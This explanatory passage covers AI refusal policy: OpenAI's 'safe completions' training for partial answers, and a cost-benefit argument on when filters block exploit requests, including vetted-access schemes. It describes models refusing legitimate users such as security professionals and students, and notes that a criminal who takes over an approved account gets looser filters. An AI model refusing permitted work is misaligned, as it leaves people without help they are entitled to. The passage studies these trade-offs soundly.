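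Instead of answering fully or refusing, a model can give a partial answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this in 2025 and called the approach safe completions. Earlier refusal training had taught models to judge the request and then either answer fully or decline. Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy allows. OpenAI reported that this made its models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe. For the question about bleach vapour in a small bathroom, a model can advise the user to leave, open a window from outside if possible and call a poison line, which helps a worried parent but gives a poisoner very little. The model still needs a line between safe and dangerous details, but it doesn't have to guess who is asking. Some users, though, need the dangerous detail itself. A professional who has to show a client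 that a flaw is exploitable can't do much with general advice.

In such cases, the content of the request can't separate good use from bad, but information about the user can. Suppose one in 100 requests for a working exploit comes from a criminal. If wrongly answering a request does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of coming from a criminal, so it should block all of these. If vetting reduces the share to one in 10,000 among approved users, the same rule favours answering them. Verified access, such as Anthropic's looser filters for vetted security professionals, changes the probability of misuse but not the harm assigned to each mistake. It doesn't help students or independent researchers who have a good reason to ask but can't get approval, and a criminal who takes over an approved account gets the looser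 filter too.
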